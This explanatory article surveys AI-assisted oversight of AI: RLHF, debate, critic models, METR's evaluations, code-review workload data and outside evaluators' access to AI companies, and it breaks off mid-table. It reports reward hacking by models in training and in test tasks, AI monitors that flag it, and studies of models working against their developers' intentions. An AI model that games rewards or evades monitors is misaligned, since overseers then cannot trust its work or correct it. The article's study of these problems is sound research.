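# AI assistants as tools for overseeing AI, and whether human oversight will stay scarce

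## What oversight is and the argument from scarcity

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means examining what it does, judging it, and being able to correct or stop it. Few people and institutions can do this for advanced systems, and they are slow and expensive. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for ways to get more oversight from the same human effort. One main idea is the oversight assistant, an AI system that helps a person judge another AI system or does part of the judging. Researchers disagree about whether such assistants can end the shortage of human oversight or only ease it for a while.

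*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. In its example, a hospital uses an AI tool to flag possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong reading for one patient. A system designer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer who sees a pattern in patient reports can order the retraining. All three are overseers, though only the radiologist looks at single outputs as they appear.

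Evaluation is the part of oversight that measures a system's abilities or behaviour, usually with scored tests. Correcting the system also requires someone who is in a position to act on the results.

### Where people enter

People oversee an AI system at three stages. During training, they rate its outputs, and the ratings shape what it learns. Before release, they test it and decide whether the results are good enough. Once it is in use, they review its work, such as code it wrote, a scan it read, or an action it proposes. However, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public, so a check tied to the release date comes too late for that internal work.

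The ratings count most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that score well. Nobody can write down a scoring rule for "a helpful answer", so developers learn one from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers. The team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the reward model, rather than a person, scored the language model's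 answers to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

RLHF is therefore already a way of saving human time. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that InstructGPT used about 20,000 hours of human feedback, which is modest for a model that many customers would use. But a reward model learns what raters approve of, which may not be what is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a model in training can exploit the difference. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the raters miss a kind of error, the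 reward model will probably miss it too, and at a much larger scale.

### Too much work, or work that is too hard

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the work is too hard or too plentiful for unaided people to judge. The literature has two standard definitions, one emphasizing limited resources and the other difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a situation in which designers can assess a result properly but lack the resources to do so often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both limited resources and difficulty as sources of the problem.

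Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative*, makes a similar case. In the situation it treats as central, a person could understand any single action of an AI system given enough time, but the system takes too many actions for anyone to spend that time on each. A project therefore has to decide how much human labour to use per action, which determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch. For extremely subtle actions, it makes no practical difference whether people could understand them in principle, because checking just one would take all the labour the project has.

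### Hours, expertise, authority

"Human oversight is scarce" can mean that there are too few reviewer hours, too little expertise to reach correct verdicts, or too little institutional authority and access to act on them.

One kind of scarcity is a shortage of reviewers' time. A programmer may be able to find the fault in an AI-written change to a program but have forty more changes waiting. Hurry also makes reviews worse, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* attributes simple rating mistakes to limited time, attention or care. The LessWrong post distinguishes throughput from latency. A team may produce too few verdicts for its budget, or it may produce enough but too late, leaving an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own) waiting for approval.

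A shortage of expertise differs from a shortage of time because adding reviewers may not help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why people cannot judge some outcomes directly: the material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network, or its effects may come late, as when somebody introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, states the general worry that AI systems take on harder and harder tasks while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not keep up. More time can partly make up for missing expertise, since a reviewer with a free month can learn a good deal. With agents, both shortages can arise at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names speed and unfamiliar subject matter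 as the two conditions under which human supervision stops scaling.

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict but be unable to act on it. Gaube and colleagues list authority, meaning permissions and access, among the preconditions for intervening. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which produces an illusion of control. Outside testers face a similar problem. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AEF-1, a voluntary standard for third-party evaluators, sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. The most expansive scheme Bodkin and colleagues know of, by Brundage and colleagues, would at its higher levels give auditors deep access for months and the authority to interview employees.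 An AI assistant can save a tester hours and may lend expertise, but it cannot give the tester a right of access or the power to halt a release.

### Coverage

The shortage of hours lends itself to arithmetic. Coverage is the share of the work needing review that actually gets a competent review:

coverage = available reviewer hours ÷ (number of items × hours per item)

with a ceiling of 100%. "Hours per item" is the time a competent review takes, which may be longer than the time a busy reviewer gives it.

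Suppose 100 reviewers each have 30 hours a week, and 20,000 items arrive each week, each needing half an hour of review. The work takes 10,000 hours and the reviewers have 3,000, so they can cover 6,000 items, or 30%. Full coverage would take 334 reviewers. The existing 100 could instead spend nine minutes on every item, but that would count as coverage only if nine minutes were enough for a sound verdict.

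An assistant changes the hours per item in the formula. If it halves the review time to fifteen minutes with no loss of accuracy, coverage doubles to 60%. If the number of items also doubles, coverage returns to 30%.

The average can also hide a worse shortage of expertise. If 2,000 of the 20,000 items need a specialist and five of the 100 reviewers qualify, those five have 150 hours for 1,000 hours of work. Coverage of the specialist items is then 15%, although coverage of all items is still 30%. The ratio also doesn't measure authority, since a team could review 100% of the items and have no power to stop anything.

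### From a budget to a plan for assistants

The idea of supervision as a limited budget goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 of a "limited oversight budget." They used the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting its work closely for a few hours. Training needs far more verdicts than anyone could supply that way, so the designers rely on signs that are easy to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that hides dirt will score well. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many easier ones. In one formal version, the learning program receives its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although its designers judge it on all of them. In the variant they found most interesting, the program requests the verdicts that would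 teach it most. They also considered having a person approve risky actions in advance, but noted that the actions might come too often or too fast for a person to review.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that programs could learn from a small amount of human feedback. People without special expertise compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robot movement. The programs learned these tasks with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and some new behaviours took about an hour of human time to teach.

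That result still depended on a person who could tell the better clip from the worse one. Three proposals in 2018 addressed tasks where nobody can tell good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, considered tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and copies of the model being trained answer those. Their experiments used five toy problems with a hand-written program in the person's place, and they said this gave no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue against each other before a human judge. To save human time, they added, a model trained to predict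 the judge's verdicts could decide most of the debates.

Leike and colleagues called their version recursive reward modelling. Developers train a first agent with ordinary human feedback on a simple task, then use it to help people evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and repeat the process with still harder tasks. To judge an AI-written novel, for instance, a person would have assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. With each round the person does a smaller part of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

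By August 2022 this had become OpenAI's policy. Its plan had three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback (RLHF), training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems follow human intentions. OpenAI said the second pillar was needed because RLHF depends on people accurately evaluating what the systems do, and people would become unable to do this for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large body of code. OpenAI chose recursive reward modelling as its main direction and had already trained models to write chapter summaries for people judging a book summary, to find supporting quotations on the web, and to criticise their own outputs.

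### The argument in premises

Behind these proposals lies an argument that the shortage need not last. Written out, it runs:

1. Human capacity limits oversight today.
2. Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it.
3. AI assistants can take over parts of the judging.
4. Assistants improve as the systems they oversee improve.
5. So the limit that human capacity sets may be temporary.

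Few people deny that human capacity limits oversight today, but there is disagreement about which kind of capacity is short. A tool that saves reviewers time would address the main problem if they mostly lack hours, but would help little if they mostly lack the authority to stop a release.

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that judging is easier than producing, but only for "many tasks". They support this partly with an example from computer science. Known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that judging a bare answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as answering it, but that asking for an explanation usually makes judging easier than answering again. Critics doubt that checking a large program or a scientific paper is like checking a round trip, since one well-hidden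 flaw can make the whole thing wrong. Irving and colleagues based debate on a related claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and regarded whether it holds in any given setting as a question for experiment.

Two objections apply to the premise that assistants can take over parts of the judging. The first is that people may rely on assistants too much, saving time by skipping checks that would have shown the assistant's verdict to be wrong. The second is that somebody has to know when the assistant is right, which requires ground truth (the correct verdict on a piece of work), and ground truth is scarce for the hardest work. OpenAI conceded in its plan that assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

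OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave early evidence for the premise that assistants keep pace. The models it tested wrote critiques of summaries, describing the flaws in them. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, and size improved the critiques more than it improved the summaries. The objection is that an assistant and the system it checks may come from the same model or similar training. They may then make correlated errors, or mistakes on the same cases, so that the assistant misses the flaws it should catch. A more capable system may also get better at producing flaws that no assistant notices.

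Someone could grant all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Coverage rises only if assistants cut the human time per item faster than the number of items grows. Some of that time may also be hard to cut, because people must still check the assistants and take responsibility for the decision. Those who think human checking will always limit oversight base much of their case on this remaining time.

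## Where human oversight falls short today

Most measurements of how much human time oversight takes, and how much work goes unchecked, come from software development, because companies there record who checked each change. There are also some figures on the experts who write tests for AI systems and the public and independent bodies that examine AI companies.

### Tests that experts write and check

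Scoring an AI system requires tasks, a way to recognise a correct result, and usually a sense of how hard the tasks are for people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, needs experts for all of these. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

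Better models need to be tested on longer tasks, which take longer to time. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and used estimates for the rest. One successful attempt at each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours in total, or about five weeks of one professional's time. A funded organisation can afford that, but if each task took a month, timing the 26 would take one person more than two years.

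Because METR has so few long tasks, its estimates for strong models are imprecise. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls even the enlarged collection nearly saturated, meaning the newest models fail few of its tasks.

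Experts also make mistakes when they write and check tasks. After publishing results based on its old collection of 170 tasks, METR removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, about a third in all, usually because a task had a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy route to reward hacking. The revision, which also added 73 tasks, raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Most of the new estimates still fall within the old confidence intervals.

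Running the tests takes human time too. An evaluation consists of about a thousand runs and should take a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to check the results. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like reward hacking, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs. METR does not promise to cover every notable model, citing limited capacity. In August 2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

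Even with more money, researchers may find fewer people willing to work without AI as a standard of comparison. METR also runs randomised trials that measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks with AI and some without. In the follow-up to its first trial, some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. METR now considers the method unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

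### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

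The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each one's monthly output after starting with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between developers and for events that affected everyone at once. It cannot fully replace a randomised trial, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

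At one company, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to AI use itself. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

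| Share of pull requests | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, although the share they reviewed fell. If early 2025 is the starting point for both the volume and the shares, the number of pull requests with a human review grew about 2.4 times, and the number with a written comment grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and they met the extra demand with quick approvals. Meanwhile, the number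 of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of work that received competent review is therefore hard to estimate from these data. Human coverage in the last months was 68% if every human review was competent, and 21% if only those with comments were. The true figure is probably between the two, because a careful reviewer may have no comments to make. The AI reviews would raise the total, but the size of the increase depends on how many faults they catch, which the study did not measure.

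He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and claim no more than that. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. But the share of reverts can fall just because the total number of pull requests grows, and neither measure captures outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The merge rate is also less informative once the reviewers have become more lenient. To find out whether the AI reviewers replaced the missing human attention, someone would have to sample merged changes and establish ground truth for each.

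Review also slowed. Comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval. This shortened the wait for many changes, so the measured delay is probably an underestimate.

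One company with generous budgets and many new code repositories is not typical, and results from open-source projects are more mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined public repositories of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was lower for those with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Review rates were lowest in a highly automated group that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, where they fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories that remained active throughout.

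Not all the evidence on speed matches the delays at He's company. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones. Projects merged the agents' work faster on average, although reviewers commented more on the work of four of the five. The agents may have had narrower tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A fast merge can mean either that the changes were easy or that nobody looked closely.

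### What overseeing an agent involves

Counts of reviewed changes leave out much of the work of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them regularly used software agents at work, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The findings are therefore self-reported habits from a small, experienced and well-equipped group using the tools of that summer.

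The developers did much of their oversight before the agent produced anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. Few watched the agent while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. If so, watching will become more important as agents take on longer jobs. Laboratories already use AI monitors to do some of this watching. The developers mostly talked about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished.

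This review of agents' code is slow, partly because developers understand code less well when they have not written it. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Developers also have to review the code again after each correction, because an agent that fixes one fault may alter something elsewhere. The hours per item in the coverage formula therefore depend on the number of rounds as well as the length of the code. Three twenty-minute rounds take an hour, even if reading only the final version would have taken twenty minutes.

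Under this pressure the developers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed the summary and the names of the functions. When the work was unfamiliar, several trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though agreement is weak evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

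Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could inspect in full. That is fair, but some of the shortcuts are riskier than others. Passing tests are good evidence when a competent person has checked the tests, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code. Experts would then have to check the tests instead, and METR's corrections show that they make mistakes there too. Trusting the agent because one doesn't know the subject is riskier, since the reviewer has no independent way to notice an error.

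### Putting a price on review

A company that cannot review everything has to decide which items people should see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at the company Scale AI, proposes treating this as a problem of cost. Under its scheme, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), an organisation first decides how often the final result must be right. It then looks for the cheapest rule for human intervention that meets this target, and tests the rule on new cases before relying on it.

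In the simplest version, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. Cases above a threshold go through automatically and the others go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate of the human review. The average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of one review. A higher threshold usually raises a, because the agent keeps only the cases it is surest of, but it also sends more work to people.

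Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They set each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Working alone on the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it met the target only when a person reviewed every case.

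Choosing one agent over another can therefore save about a quarter of the reviewing, even when a scored test would rank the two as equal. The weak point of the calculation is h, the reviewers' accuracy. Nobody reviewed the cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They calculated that Sonnet 5's rule would still meet the target if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. The rule for another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would need 89.0%, only one percentage point below the assumed accuracy.

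The assumption also shapes the results at higher targets. At 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of its cases, but that figure mostly reflects the set-up rather than how much oversight reliable work needs. The researchers added a safety margin of five points when choosing thresholds, which raised the requirement to 90%, exactly what they assumed human reviewers could achieve on their own.

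In practice h would probably vary. The threshold is designed to send people the cases that are hard for the agent, and Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that these may be hard for people too. Reviewers may also do worse as their workload grows, and the doubling of quick approvals at He's company is some reason to expect this. A hospital that wanted to use the formula would have to test its own reviewers on cases with known answers, at the workload they would face in practice. READY can show how many reviews a given agent requires only after this testing, which itself takes expert time.

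### Public bodies and outside evaluators

Governments have set up their own agencies to test AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful ones before release. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the best-funded agency of its kind and puts its budget at about £66 million a year. In October 2026, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported plans to give the institute another £120 million. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the same budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

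The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bill before Congress would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre required. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more in the private sector. A larger budget would help with salaries, but the centre would still compete with AI companies for the same experts.

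Independent evaluators are also small. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and said in early 2026 that it was investing heavily in hiring. Demand for its work has since grown. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

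Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what the company removed.

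Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The details that a company most wants to protect can be the ones that an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

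OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether training rewarded models for working against the company's intentions, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect such behaviour. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

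*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), the accord covers the use of an external auditor. If other signatories look for auditors too, they will draw on a small field in which METR already works for both Anthropic and OpenAI while maintaining its own tests.

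"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reports and test results, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, and his comment is a prediction rather than a finding. But better access does give evaluators more to read. They can review all of a finished report, but when they can see the whole company, they have to choose what to review.

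### Which shortages an assistant could ease

He's company was mostly short of reviewers' time, and more reviewers with the same skills would have eased the load. Its reviewers knew the code and could comment usefully on it, but they had twice as much to review. METR's backlog of models and the six evaluators' reading load at Anthropic are also partly due to a shortage of time. Assistants are most promising for this kind of shortage because they can narrow down what a person must read, and a competent person can check a sample of what they let through. He's company already uses AI reviewers but doesn't yet know how much they miss.

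The developer who shipped code in Go lacked expertise, and ten colleagues who knew no Go would not have helped him. CAISI faces the same shortage of expertise when it hires. An assistant could explain the code or point out suspicious lines, but a user who cannot judge the explanation is just trusting a different AI system. METR's missing human times are a special case because they are meant to measure how long skilled people take. An AI system can estimate those times but cannot replace the people being timed.

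Better assistants do little to give evaluators more access or authority. Reading faster would not let METR examine Anthropic's model architecture, and being more certain that an OpenAI employee's unconfirmed remark is true would not let Apollo publish it. The companies also choose who evaluates them, and none of the reported terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or a release. Evaluators may even need the company's consent to use an assistant, since they must have permission to show confidential records to an AI system before it can search them.

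## Assistants that help a person judge one piece of work

In the simplest form of assisted judging, an AI system helps a person judge a piece of work. The assistant may write a critique, supply evidence such as passages from web pages that bear on a factual claim, or suggest a verdict. The person can accept or ignore this help and gives the final verdict, which depends on both how good the assistant is and how well the person notices when it is wrong.

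In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) explains how to measure whether people rely on an assistant too much or too little. Researchers have people judge work with and without the assistant, then look separately at the cases where it was right and where it was wrong. People are over-relying on the assistant if they do worse with it than alone when it is wrong, and relying on it too little if they still make mistakes when it is right. A gain in average accuracy can hide over-reliance, since the assistant may be right often enough to offset the errors it causes when it is wrong.

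### Training a critic

OpenAI trained its first critic models to imitate people. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to write questions about short texts, answers to them, critiques of a model's answers, and judgments of whether critiques were helpful. They then trained language models to produce all four. One question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story is set in a video game.

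Saunders and colleagues found that people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some of the answers had been deliberately written by a person to mislead readers with a particular flaw, and assisted readers found that flaw about 50% more often too. The researchers also compared how well models could predict that an answer had a flaw with how well they could describe one, and found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. A model may therefore detect a flaw without describing it to the person it is assisting.

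Two years later OpenAI trained a critic of computer code, CriticGPT, with human feedback instead of imitation. This raised a difficulty, since a contractor who does not know what is wrong with a program cannot easily tell an accurate critique from a plausible one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with it by planting the errors:

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as a code reviewer would. An existing critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
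2. The contractor reads several critiques of the altered program. For each, the contractor rates whether it catches the planted bug, whether it leaves out anything serious, whether it includes invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it is overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the ratings for overall helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to score higher with the reward model.

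Because the bug is planted, the contractor knows of at least one real flaw in each program. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique of those programs was better.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. On code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

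The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison combines two benefits, because the critic both chose which answers to re-examine and pointed to the suspected flaw. An organisation short of reviewers could use the critic only to choose which answers to re-examine, though about three in four flagged answers in this test had no large change in rating.

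### Finding more flaws and inventing more

A critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. Suppose 100 programs contain 20 serious bugs. A cautious critic reports 15 problems, of which 12 are real, and a thorough one reports 48, of which 18 are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each report, checking takes 75 minutes for the cautious critic and 240 for the thorough one. The thorough critic finds six more bugs, each requiring about 28 extra minutes of checking. That might be worthwhile for software that handles payments but not for a script that someone will run once. The comparison also holds only if the person correctly rejects all 30 of the thorough critic's false reports.

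CriticGPT has a setting for this. The system builds up 28 candidate critiques in stages and chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length setting × number of passages criticised

A higher length setting favours critiques that cover more of the program and make more claims, both true and false. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the setting but did not know which value would produce the best training data.

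Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more complete but contained fewer invented or trivial problems. The contractors mostly filtered the output of a system that was already better than they were at finding bugs. The programs were short and didn't require searching through several files, so the experiment is a limited guide to reviewing the work of today's coding agents.

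### AI code reviewers in use

Companies have since started using AI to review their own code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) gives growing review workloads as one reason. Much of the published data tracks what happened to the reviewers' comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. It contrasts this with a Google tool that suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments. Developers used that tool to address 7.5% of all comments. The two percentages measure different things, and neither measures how many faults the tools found.

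Even the Beko figure is hard to interpret. A developer can resolve a comment by fixing the fault, making a change that doesn't fix it, or closing the discussion. Some tools now mark comments as resolved automatically, and in those cases the figure may not reflect a person's opinion.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers who use these tools said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, the most frequent complaint. Only 11% had scaled back AI review after negative feedback, while 55% had given the AI reviewer instructions specific to their team or code and 46% had given it access to code or documentation. These answers are impressions, and they may understate how much the tools miss, since developers can only report omissions that somebody later noticed.

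### Sandwiching

Researchers can test whether assistance improves verdicts only on work that people cannot judge well alone but whose correct verdict somebody knows. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from experts, who then score the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians check the advice at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any expert, except that here experts can find their mistakes.

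Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but not retrain it, and the researchers used published answer keys instead of experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other used QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story, so they depended on the assistant to find the relevant parts.

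| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
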